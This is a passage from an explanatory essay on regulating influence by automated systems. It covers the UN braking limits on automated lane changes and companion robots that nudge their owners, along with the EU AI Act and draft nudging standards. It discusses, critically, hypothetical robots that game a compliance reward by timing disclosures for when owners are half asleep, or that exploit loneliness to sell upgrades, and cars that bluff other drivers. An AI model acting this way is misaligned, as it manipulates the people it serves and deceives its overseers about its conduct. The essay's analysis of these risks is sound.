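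Regulators are also looking at Tesla's robotaxis, though mainly for other reasons. In September 2026, NHTSA began investigating how Tesla had certified the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, as meeting federal safety standards, Carscoops reports. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that by October the agency was also reviewing a petition which claims that the robotaxis speed in active school zones, and that the fleet concerned has about 1,000 vehicles. Speeding is comparatively easy to investigate because the car's speed can be compared with a posted limit. An investigator would need a similar limit on how much braking a car may cause to judge whether a driving profile pushes other drivers too hard.

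## A rule on how hard a lane change may make others brake

Two United Nations regulations already limit how hard some automated lane changes may make the driver behind brake. Governments agree on these and other technical rules for new vehicles at a forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Regulation 79 covers steering equipment, including systems that change lanes after the driver switches on the indicator. Regulation 157 covers cars that can keep their lane, control their speed and change lanes on their own, while a person in the driving seat stays ready to take over.

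### The required gap

Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), a car's lane-changing system must call off a lane change if a vehicle approaching in the next lane would have to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared. Braking at that rate slows a car by about 11 km/h every second. The rule assumes that the approaching driver starts braking 0.4 seconds after the lane change begins. It also requires that the distance between the vehicles never fall below what the lane-changing car travels in one second.

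Let *u* be the speed of the approaching vehicle and *v* the speed of the lane-changing car, both in metres per second. The smallest permitted gap at the start of the manoeuvre, in metres, is

S = (*u* − *v*) × *t*₁ + (*u* − *v*)² / (2*d*) + *v* × *t*₂,

where *t*₁ is the 0.4 seconds before braking, *d* is the braking rate of 3 metres per second squared, and *t*₂ is the one-second gap that must remain. The first term is how much the approaching vehicle closes in before it brakes. The second is how much it closes in while braking down to the other car's speed, and the third is the distance left over.

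Suppose the approaching vehicle is doing 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second) and the lane-changing car 100 km/h (27.8). The difference is 8.33 metres per second, so the required gap is

8.33 × 0.4 + 8.33² / 6 + 27.8 × 1 = 3.3 + 11.6 + 27.8 = 42.7 metres.

The gap shrinks as the approaching vehicle's speed gets closer to 100 km/h.

| Approaching vehicle | Before braking | While braking | One-second gap | Required gap |
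|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 km/h | 3.3 m | 11.6 m | 27.8 m | 42.7 m |
| 120 km/h | 2.2 m | 5.1 m | 27.8 m | 35.1 m |
| 110 km/h | 1.1 m | 1.3 m | 27.8 m | 30.2 m |
| 100 km/h | 0 m | 0 m | 27.8 m | 27.8 m |

The formula treats any vehicle going faster than 130 km/h as if it were going 130. A driver doing 160 km/h, which is legal on parts of the German autobahn, would need a gap of about 81 metres to get the same protection, but Regulation 79 requires only 43.

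### A cap on forcing

The rule limits how hard a lane change may make another driver brake, but still allows forcing them to brake. In the example, a driver who stayed at 130 km/h would hit the lane-changing car about five seconds later, so they have to brake unless another lane is free.

The rule needs only two speeds and a distance, which sensors can measure and an inspector can check on a test track. It doesn't require knowing what the driver wants, whereas the planners described earlier had to estimate a driver's reward and sometimes whether the driver was paying attention. The rule applies equally to patient and impatient drivers, so a car gains nothing by finding out who is likely to give way.

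Regulation 79 gives the driver behind some warning, because the indicator must be on for at least three seconds before the car starts to cross the line. This helps make up for the 0.4 seconds allowed for reacting, which looks too short for a human. The one-second gap also leaves some room for error. If the driver in the example starts braking a second late, and no harder than the rule assumes, they end up about 19 metres behind the other car instead of 28, which is uncomfortably close at 100 km/h but avoids a crash. However, the formula makes no allowance for ice, on which a car may be unable to brake at 3 metres per second squared.

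### Reasons and urgency

Under Regulation 79, the driver decides whether there is a reason to change lanes and switches on the indicator. Under Regulation 157, the car decides, so UNECE added conditions. The car must have a reason to change lanes, such as overtaking a slower vehicle or being unable to continue in its current lane. It must also "aim not to" make an approaching vehicle slow down, particularly if the lane change is not urgent. If traffic makes some braking necessary, the limit is again 3 metres per second squared.

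These two requirements resemble the earlier suggestion to combine a courtesy term with a ceiling on the driver's loss. The ceiling alone would let a planner make other drivers brake right up to the limit whenever that saved its passenger a moment. The duty to aim lower is meant to prevent this, but it is much harder to enforce than a limit of 3.4, which an inspector can check by measuring the braking, because a manufacturer can always say that its car was aiming for less than 2.9.

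Regulation 157 also lets a car use a smaller gap if it first shows its intention by drifting gradually towards the line, presumably because the driver behind has had time to notice. The 0.4-second figure applies only if the car has already been moving sideways for at least a second with the approaching vehicle in full view. Otherwise the car must assume that the driver will take 1.4 seconds to start braking, which raises the required gap in the example from 43 to 51 metres.

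The limits are looser in an emergency. If the person in the driving seat does not respond to a request to take over, the car must bring itself to a safe stop, which may mean changing lanes. It must then aim not to make anyone brake harder than 3.7 metres per second squared. If it has signalled for three seconds, drifted visibly for one and is heading for the hard shoulder or a slower lane, a gap of half a second is enough. At the same speeds as before, it would need only about 23 metres. The rule thus allows a car to impose more on others to reach safety than to overtake, and most people would probably allow this too.

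Some of the manoeuvres described earlier would be hard to reconcile with Regulation 157. One car edged into the next lane to see whether a driver was paying attention, then moved back, but testing a driver is not among the purposes for which the regulation allows a car to cross a lane marking. Under the regulation, a lane change must also be "predictable and manageable" for others and should aim to be one continuous movement, and a bluff would probably not meet those requirements either.

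### What the number leaves out

A car can comply with the braking limit and still hold up the drivers behind it. If the driver in the example has to stay behind the automated car at 100 km/h for a minute, they end up 500 metres behind where they would have been, a delay of about 14 seconds. The formula does not count this delay. Under Regulation 157, if the car has left the vehicle behind too little headway, it may not brake any harder for two seconds after moving in, unless it has to for safety or to meet another requirement. After that, the lane-change rules do not stop it from gradually slowing the driver further.

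The formula also applies to each lane change separately. If a commuter has to brake at 2.9 metres per second squared for ten cars from the same fleet every morning, all ten lane changes are permitted, because inspectors approve a type of vehicle, not a fleet's behaviour over months.

The formula covers only the vehicle approaching in the target lane and does not count braking by drivers further back. Regulation 157 does address this problem elsewhere. When the automated car restores its own following distance, it must try to avoid "string instability", in which a following vehicle amplifies a change in the speed of the one ahead.

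The rule also doesn't account for the fear a driver feels when cut off. The limit should still reduce that fear somewhat, since much of it probably comes from hard braking and a small gap. A regulator could reduce it further by choosing a lower limit, such as 2 metres per second squared, which would raise the gap in the example to about 48 metres.

### When traffic leaves no gap

A car that needs a larger gap will find fewer of them. Suppose traffic is moving at 50 km/h and drivers leave 20 metres between cars. An automated car 5 metres long needs 13.9 metres behind it for the one-second gap, which leaves about a metre in front. Regulation 157 sets its normal following distance at that speed at 20.8 metres. To have the proper distance both in front and behind, it would need a space of nearly 40 metres, about twice what the other drivers leave.

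Human drivers don't wait for such gaps. In the robotaxi recordings discussed earlier, the median gap when someone cut in front of another human driver was 9.57 metres. Above about 34 km/h, a one-second gap is longer than that.

Germany raised this problem in 2020, arguing that the formula ignores changes in the vehicles' speeds and so requires gaps that seldom occur in some traffic, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020), an entry on a site that tracks vehicle rules. It said that existing systems with exemptions from the formula were performing safely, and proposed letting each manufacturer use its own formula if it kept to the same safety principle. The working party asked Germany and the Netherlands to revise the idea together. The carmakers' association, OICA, separately sought a tolerance in the limit but withdrew that part of its proposal in February 2021, according to GlobalAutoRegs'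 *UN R79* (2021).

Germany had a point, because the driver behind doesn't have to brake as hard if the car speeds up as it changes lanes. Regulation 157 now requires the car to take its own acceleration into account. Letting companies write their own formulas would have been riskier, because a loose formula burdens the drivers behind, who are not the company's customers.

Regulation 157 also lets a car start the lane-change procedure, which begins with the indicator, when enough space is "expected to become available shortly". The car can therefore nudge other drivers to make room by signalling and drifting towards the marking, but it may cross the line and force its way in only once the gap meets the limit.

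Under both regulations, a person can then take the wheel. That person may well squeeze into a gap that the system had to refuse, so a strict limit on the machine doesn't necessarily spare the driver behind from braking hard. A driverless taxi has no one to take over and may get stuck, the kind of problem that led Waymo to make its cars more assertive. The limit could be somewhat higher for a car that is stuck, as it already is for one making an emergency stop. The car should have to wait a certain time first, because otherwise it could count as stuck whenever its passenger was in a hurry.

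### Where the limit applies

Regulations 79 and 157 belong to a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise one another's vehicle approvals. At the time of votes in June 2025, 50 parties were applying Regulation 79 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R79*, 2025) and 59 were applying Regulation 157 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2025). The rules protect people only on some roads. Drivers can activate the lane-change system in Regulation 79 only on divided roads that pedestrians and cyclists may not use, so its formula does not protect people on city streets.

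Newer driver-assistance systems can also be approved under Regulation 171, which UNECE wrote partly to allow features that go beyond the limits in the 2018 version of Regulation 79.

The United States is not a party to the 1958 agreement, so neither regulation binds a Waymo in San Francisco. The states set ordinary traffic law, and California's vehicle code, for example, allows a driver to leave a lane only when they can do so with "reasonable safety". A court could apply this rule to a dangerous merge, but the rule sets no limit on how hard others may be made to brake, and a driver who had to slow down sharply without being in danger may have no complaint under it.

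Britain takes part in the UN system, and its Highway Code also tells human drivers to check, before changing lanes, that they will not force another road user to change course or speed. Taken literally, this is stricter than the UN formula, because even gentle braking is a change of speed. Drivers at busy junctions constantly ignore this advice. Doing so is not in itself an offence, although a court can take it into account. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 compares automated cars with "careful and competent" human drivers, which leaves open how much a careful driver may make others brake.

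### The 2026 rules on disrupting traffic

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum adopted a broader set of rules for vehicles that drive themselves without relying on a person to take over. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UNECE official who expected the rules to take effect under the 1958 agreement in January 2027. If that timetable holds, they are not yet in force. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put the wait at only about a month. The January date seems more likely, because Regulation 157 also took about seven months to come into force after its adoption in June 2020.

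The forum added the same rules to a separate 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that each of these countries is expected to begin its own process to adopt some or all of the text into national law, and must explain why if it decides it cannot. The American vote therefore did not by itself limit what robotaxis may do to other drivers.

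The new rules rely less on fixed numbers. The law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that a manufacturer must make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. WAM reports that the vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. What this standard allows depends on whether "competent" describes how people should merge or how they usually do.

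In April 2026, Britain proposed a clarification to the draft guidance on a paragraph about unreasonable disruption of traffic. Under the proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a vehicle may interact normally with traffic even when this makes other people adjust their speed, as when it joins from a ramp, slows for a traffic light or waits to turn. The draft guidance was due to go to the working party in September, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) notes that it adds no obligations of its own.

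"Unreasonable" can cover behavior that a braking limit misses. An authority could apply it to a car that holds a driver at half their speed for several minutes, a fleet that forces its way in at the same ramp all morning, or a timid car that blocks a street. But a driver can show much more easily that a car broke a numerical limit than that it acted unreasonably, and the manufacturer is the first to argue what the word means. The examples in the British proposal all involve ordinary driving, so they don't settle whether a car may make someone brake just to save its passenger ten seconds. Regulators could keep a fixed braking limit as a minimum protection and use the broader test for delay and repetition.

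## Companion robots that nudge their owners

A limit on braking works for cars because the pressure they put on other drivers is physical and easy to measure. A companion robot, meant to live with someone as a helper or friend, can change what that person does just by looking pleased or disappointed. Jason Borenstein, an ethicist, and Ron Arkin, a roboticist, both at Georgia Tech, have asked whether engineers should use this power to make people better. Their 2016 paper, *Robotic Nudges*, discusses companions that would nudge their owners to treat others more fairly. They then turned to robots that would encourage empathy and gifts to charity. They wanted to start a debate and did not conclude that anyone should build such robots.

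The task of these companion robots is to change their owners, whereas a merging car influences another driver in order to get into the lane.

### What a body adds

A phone can remind someone to visit a relative, but a robot can also come closer, cross its arms, tilt its head or pat its owner on the back. In one example from Borenstein and Arkin, a robot taps a parent who is working to draw their attention to a child who has been watching television alone for a long time. In another, a robot smiles when children share their toys and looks disappointed when one refuses. A robot could also make "sad eyes" when its owner turns down a request for a donation and look happy once they give.

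A companion robot could be present for much more of the day than an advertisement. Borenstein and Arkin imagine one that stays with its owner during meals, exercise and evening television. It could learn the owner's habits and wait for a "vulnerable moment" to mention a charity.

Researchers already use several of these methods to improve people's health. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change*, a 2026 review, found nine studies in which robots tailored their persuasion to the individual and nine in which they tried to build a bond. In five studies the robot kept eye contact while persuading, and in four it moved closer.

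A bond with the robot seems to make its nudges more effective. In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025), a robot tried to get people who had been sitting to stand up and walk. Strategies that focused on the relationship between person and robot worked better than traditional ones. But repeated sessions did not significantly strengthen the relationship, so a robot may not become more persuasive just by being around longer.

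### Twelve people and a robot that disagreed with them

In *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots* (2025), Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues tested how far a robot could move people's decisions. They connected Pepper, a humanoid robot, to a language model that wrote its arguments and chose its gestures. Twelve people each did three tasks with it, dividing 100 Swiss francs among three fictional charities, 20 school lessons among five subjects, and 400 grams of food among five kinds of ingredient.

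After each first attempt at dividing the money, lessons or food, Pepper argued for whichever option the person had given the least. It could answer questions but was instructed not to compromise. The person then made the division again. The researchers measured persuasion by the percentage change in the amount people gave to the option Pepper recommended. With only twelve participants, they drew no statistical conclusions and relied mainly on interviews and transcripts. They concluded that such robots can influence people's decisions, but that Pepper's persuasiveness depended heavily on the context.

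The study was a pilot with no control group, so it can't show how much of any change was due to the robot. Some people might have revised their answers if someone had simply asked them to think again. The option with the smallest share also had more room to rise than to fall. Because the charities were fictional, participants lost nothing by being persuaded.

Still, Pepper chose its side by a rule unrelated to which charity or school subject deserved more, so it would have defended healthcare to one person and education to the next. Participants responded well to polite suggestions backed by reasons, so the robot did engage their judgement. But if a robot can find good reasons for any conclusion, its designer can use it to promote whichever one they choose.

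### Whose idea of the good

A designer who wants a robot to encourage good behaviour has to decide what counts as good. Borenstein and Arkin point out that ethical theories disagree, for example about whether to lie for someone's benefit. They use the political philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice as an example. Under its two main principles, everyone should have the most extensive basic liberty compatible with the same liberty for others, and inequalities of wealth and authority are just only if they benefit everyone, in particular the least advantaged.

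They argue that the world would be better if more people acted to promote social justice, and that robots might get them to do so. They cite research suggesting that children develop both a dislike of inequality and a favouritism towards their own group between the ages of 3 and 8. A robot could encourage children to share at playtime and to play with others outside their usual circle. It could also find free time in an adult's calendar and suggest helping with a literacy campaign.

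Rawls's theory is an awkward basis for this proposal. He intended his principles mainly for a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and economy, so a child who won't share a toy doesn't violate them. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued against Rawls that a just society also needs people to act on egalitarian values in their own lives. The proposal seems to depend on a view more like Cohen's.

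The charity example fits Rawls even less well. Borenstein and Arkin suggest that if heart disease runs in the owner's family, the robot could recommend giving to the American Heart Association. This might well raise more money, but it directs gifts towards causes close to the owner, who may be far from the least advantaged. Steering gifts this way resembles the favouritism the playtime robot is supposed to reduce. Borenstein and Arkin acknowledge a similar problem with empathy, which can lead people to prefer some groups unfairly.

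Rawls's first principle also restricts how a robot may pursue the second. It protects basic liberties, which Rawls held that a society may not trade for a fairer distribution of wealth. If those liberties include deciding for oneself what one owes to other people, as freedom of conscience suggests, then the theory supports, at most, a robot that encourages its owner without pressure and lets them refuse.

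### Opt in, opt out and no way out

Borenstein and Arkin compare three levels of owner control. Under "opt in", the robot nudges only in ways that the owner has selected. Under "opt out", it nudges from the start, but the owner can change the setting. Under "no way out", the owner can't turn off nudges towards social justice and can avoid them only by not buying or using the robot.

Opting in shows the most respect for the owner's choice, but many people never get round to changing a setting, even when it would benefit them. Some employees don't join a pension plan even though their employer would contribute at no cost to them. The opt-out design takes advantage of this inertia, so it could do more good. But the designer is then using one nudge, the default setting, to get people to accept all the others, and an owner who has never opened the settings menu has hardly agreed to any of them.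 This matters little for a reminder to take medicine, which most patients would want, but more for appeals to charity, about which people reasonably differ.

An off switch is less useful if using it is unpleasant. The robotic dinosaur Pleo cries as if in pain when someone pushes it over, and this noticeably affects people who see it. Suppose a companion robot looked just as hurt whenever its owner tried to turn off its charity appeals. The switch would still work, but the appeals would not be easy to refuse, as a nudge has to be.

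Borenstein and Arkin illustrate what a case for "no way out" might look like with speed limiters on some cars, and phones whose users can't stop the police from tracking their location. The comparison with speed limiters is weak because a limiter stops a driver from endangering others, and declining to volunteer endangers nobody. Borenstein and Arkin also suggest that robot nudges could be less invasive than using drugs to improve people's morals, since the owner can shut a robot off. A robot with no way out would lose much of that advantage, because the owner would have to give up its help to escape its moral guidance.

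Even if the owner chose the robot's settings freely, that choice doesn't cover children and guests, who did not choose them. A guest may not know the settings exist. Borenstein and Arkin note that a parent may offer a child a reward for behaving well, but a stranger should not. They infer that what a robot may do should depend partly on how familiar it is with the person.

### Whether a nudge still works once the owner knows

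*Robot nudgers. What About Transparency?* (Calboli, 2022) argues that the debate about robot nudges had neglected whether people can tell that a robot is steering them. Some nudges are easy to notice because they make people stop and think, such as a cooling-off period before a major decision. Others work through mental shortcuts. For example, more people get vaccinated if they receive an appointment that they would have to cancel, though they don't see how much the appointment itself is swaying them. A robot could steer its owner even less visibly by rearranging the pantry.

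Whether disclosure spoils a nudge probably depends on how the nudge works. Some airports put pictures of flies in urinals to improve men's aim, and Calboli notes that users can see both the fly and its purpose. Pepper argued openly and still seems to have influenced people's decisions. Disclosure is more likely to spoil a nudge that relies on a false belief. Borenstein and Arkin warn that an owner may think the robot really is happy when it smiles after a donation. If the owner gave for that reason and would stop on learning that the robot felt nothing, the smile counts as manipulation under the test applied earlier to merging cars.

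The main worry about disclosure is that it could provoke reactance, the urge to resist when one's freedom seems threatened. Calboli thinks a robot that explained every nudge might become so annoying that its owner avoided it, though this would need testing. A robot could instead adjust its explanations to each person, since it can recognise faces. Some owners might want to hear about every nudge, while others might prefer to spot them on their own.

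The hardest case is an owner with obesity who believes that any disclosure would ruin their attempt to lose weight, and who asks the robot to keep its nudges secret permanently. Calboli compares this to John Stuart Mill's problem of whether people may sell themselves into slavery, and leaves the question open. A time limit might be a reasonable compromise. The robot could keep its methods secret for three months, then show the owner a full record and let them decide whether to continue.

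Calboli also asks whether robots should collect data to find the most effective mix of nudging and disclosure. The data could help people reach their own goals, but being watched might itself provoke reactance. Another danger arises if the robot's task reward counts only how often the owner complies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an owner follows 60% of undisclosed nudges, 40% if the robot explains them at breakfast, and 58% if it explains them at bedtime, when the owner is half asleep. A robot that had to disclose its nudges but could choose when would learn to do it at bedtime. Engineers could prevent this by fixing the time and form of the explanation so that the planner cannot adjust them.

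### The owner's good, other people's good and the maker's profit

The best justification for a nudge is that it helps the person nudged. In philosophy, weak paternalism means steering people towards what they would have chosen with better information or a clearer head. If a robot gets an owner who wants to be fitter to walk more, the owner benefits and can judge whether the benefit is worth the nagging. The method still matters, though. Borenstein and Arkin describe a robot that detects smoke and keeps repeating "please do not smoke cigarettes in here", which might only make the owner angry and keen to avoid the robot.

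When a robot nudges its owner for someone else's good, the nudge can't be justified by the owner's own benefit, because the owner may end up worse off. Borenstein and Arkin worry about users who give so much to charity that they can't pay their bills or save for their children's education. A different defence might be that the owner owes something to the person who benefits. This is fairly convincing when the robot nudges a parent to spend time with a child who has been alone all afternoon. It is much less convincing when the robot nudges its owner to give to a particular charity, since even someone who ought to give can choose where.

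A robot may also steer its owner to make its own task easier. Owning a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, reportedly makes people want to be cleaner, and a tidier floor is presumably easier to vacuum. This is influence in the strict sense, but it is harmless because the robot's task matches the owner's aim in buying it, which was to get a clean floor.

A companion robot's task can conflict with its owner's interests when the task includes making money for the manufacturer. Suppose a robot has learned that its owner feels lonely on Sunday evenings, and suggests a paid upgrade then because that is when they are most likely to agree. The owner pays and the manufacturer benefits. Weak paternalism counts against this nudge, because the owner might well refuse with a clearer head. The owner also doesn't owe the manufacturer a purchase in the way a parent owes a child attention. Their consent to the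 robot's help doesn't cover the sale either, since they let it learn about their loneliness so that it could keep them company.

Research on chatbots suggests that such a relationship could be valuable to a seller. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), people could donate to a charity promoted by a chatbot. Each additional point in their rating of how close they felt to the chatbot was associated with a gift about €1.00 larger, and each additional point in their rating of its competence with a gift €0.92 larger. Their trust in the chatbot and view of its competence explained about 22% of the variation in gifts, while their belief that donations make a difference explained only 4%. These are correlations, and chatbots lack the physical presence of robots, but the results suggest that people may respond more to the one asking than to the merits of the cause.

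*Autonomy*, part of HRI Value Compass' guide to values in human-robot interaction, reports a common concern that robots will promote their makers' interests, particularly to children and older people who don't notice it. Parents have already complained that Hello Barbie, a doll that sends children's speech to software in the cloud, could let companies advertise to children covertly.

Manufacturers have to earn money, and profit is not a problem when it comes from helping the owner, as when someone recommends their exercise robot to a friend. Shops and advertisers also steer people for profit, but a companion robot lives in its owner's home and may know when they are lonely. A useful test is whether the robot would give the same advice, at the same moment, if the company earned nothing from it. A reminder to take prescribed medicine would pass, while the Sunday evening sales pitch for an upgrade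 would fail. So would a suggestion to buy vitamins the owner doesn't need, even if the company presents it as health advice.

### What the European ban leaves alone

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative AI since February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the main prohibition into four conditions, all of which must hold:

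- Someone sells the AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the aim or effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they do something they otherwise would not have done.
- This causes significant harm to them or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

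A second prohibition covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. Fines for violating either prohibition can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

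Neither prohibition requires anyone to have intended the manipulation. The guidelines cover systems that learn manipulative techniques in training, and cite the paper by Carroll and colleagues. A company therefore could not excuse a harmful companion merely by showing that no engineer had programmed the behaviour. The 2016 planner's car similarly backed up at an intersection without anyone having programmed it to do so.

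The requirement of significant harm excludes most of the nudges that Borenstein and Arkin discuss. The Commission's examples show roughly what counts as significant harm.

| Example | Position under the guidelines | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A toy rewards a child for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects | Prohibited | Serious injury is likely |
| A care robot forces an older person into activities against their will | Prohibited if serious harm is likely | It can badly damage mental health |
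| A companion seems human so that people use it more | Outside the ban without other manipulation or unhealthy dependence | Significant harm is unlikely |
| A chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking | Outside the ban | The discomfort is temporary and the health benefit lasting |

The smoking example shows that the law does not prohibit hidden steering as such. Under the Act, the damage caused matters more than the concealment. Someone who thinks people are entitled to know when a machine is steering them would object to the chatbot even if it worked.

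When judging whether harm is significant, the European Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Small harms can also add up, and a recital of the EU AI Act mentions harms that accumulate over time. A robot that got its owner to spend €2 more each day would cost them €730 a year, which could be serious for someone on a small pension but trivial for someone rich. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that national authorities have to decide such cases individually and that the Commission's guidelines do not bind them.

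The European Commission does not count loneliness as a vulnerability under the second prohibition, because anyone can be lonely. A companion robot that exploited a 40-year-old owner's loneliness could be banned only under the first, where the authority must also show that the robot impaired the owner's ability to make an informed decision.

Other rules cover some of what the ban leaves out. European consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices without requiring significant harm, so it might apply to the Sunday evening sales pitch, but it is less likely to apply when a robot presses its owner to volunteer. Since August 2026, companies have also had to tell users when they are interacting with an AI system, Legal 500 reports. This tells the owner of a talking robot very little, since it doesn't disclose what the robot is steering them towards.

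### Two unfinished standards

Technical standards could cover steering that is too mild for the ban. The engineers' association IEEE approved a project to write one, P7008, in June 2017. The original authorisation for IEEE's *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* (2017) was due to expire at the end of 2021, but the standard is still a draft more than nine years after the project began.

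The scope of IEEE's *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* has changed. IEEE earlier planned to set out the typical kinds of nudges, which it defined as "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations" designed to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. This definition was broader than the usual one because it did not require a nudge to be easy to refuse. The current description concentrates on how organisations design, monitor and evaluate systems that influence people subtly. Organisations would have to produce documents showing that they had taken adequate steps to prevent harm.

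The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Wanted*, a call for people to join the work, describes the ethical basis as respect for "informed, non-coerced choice". That principle may be hard to apply to actual nudges. *Nudging Robot Engineers* (2021), a poster about the project, gives the examples of a system that nudges people away from gendered nouns and robots that try to enforce mask-wearing and social distancing during the COVID pandemic. Many people supported those aims and many others resented them. A careful design process can't settle that disagreement, but it can make a company state openly which aim it has chosen.

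A second standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers nudges enhanced by AI. It is also a draft, registered as a draft international standard in April 2026, and will include guidelines and requirements for responsible design. For companion robots, the most useful requirement would be to separate nudges by whom they benefit and keep sales nudges off unless the owner turns them on. Without such a limit, a company could document a nudge to buy an upgrade as thoroughly as a nudge to take a walk.
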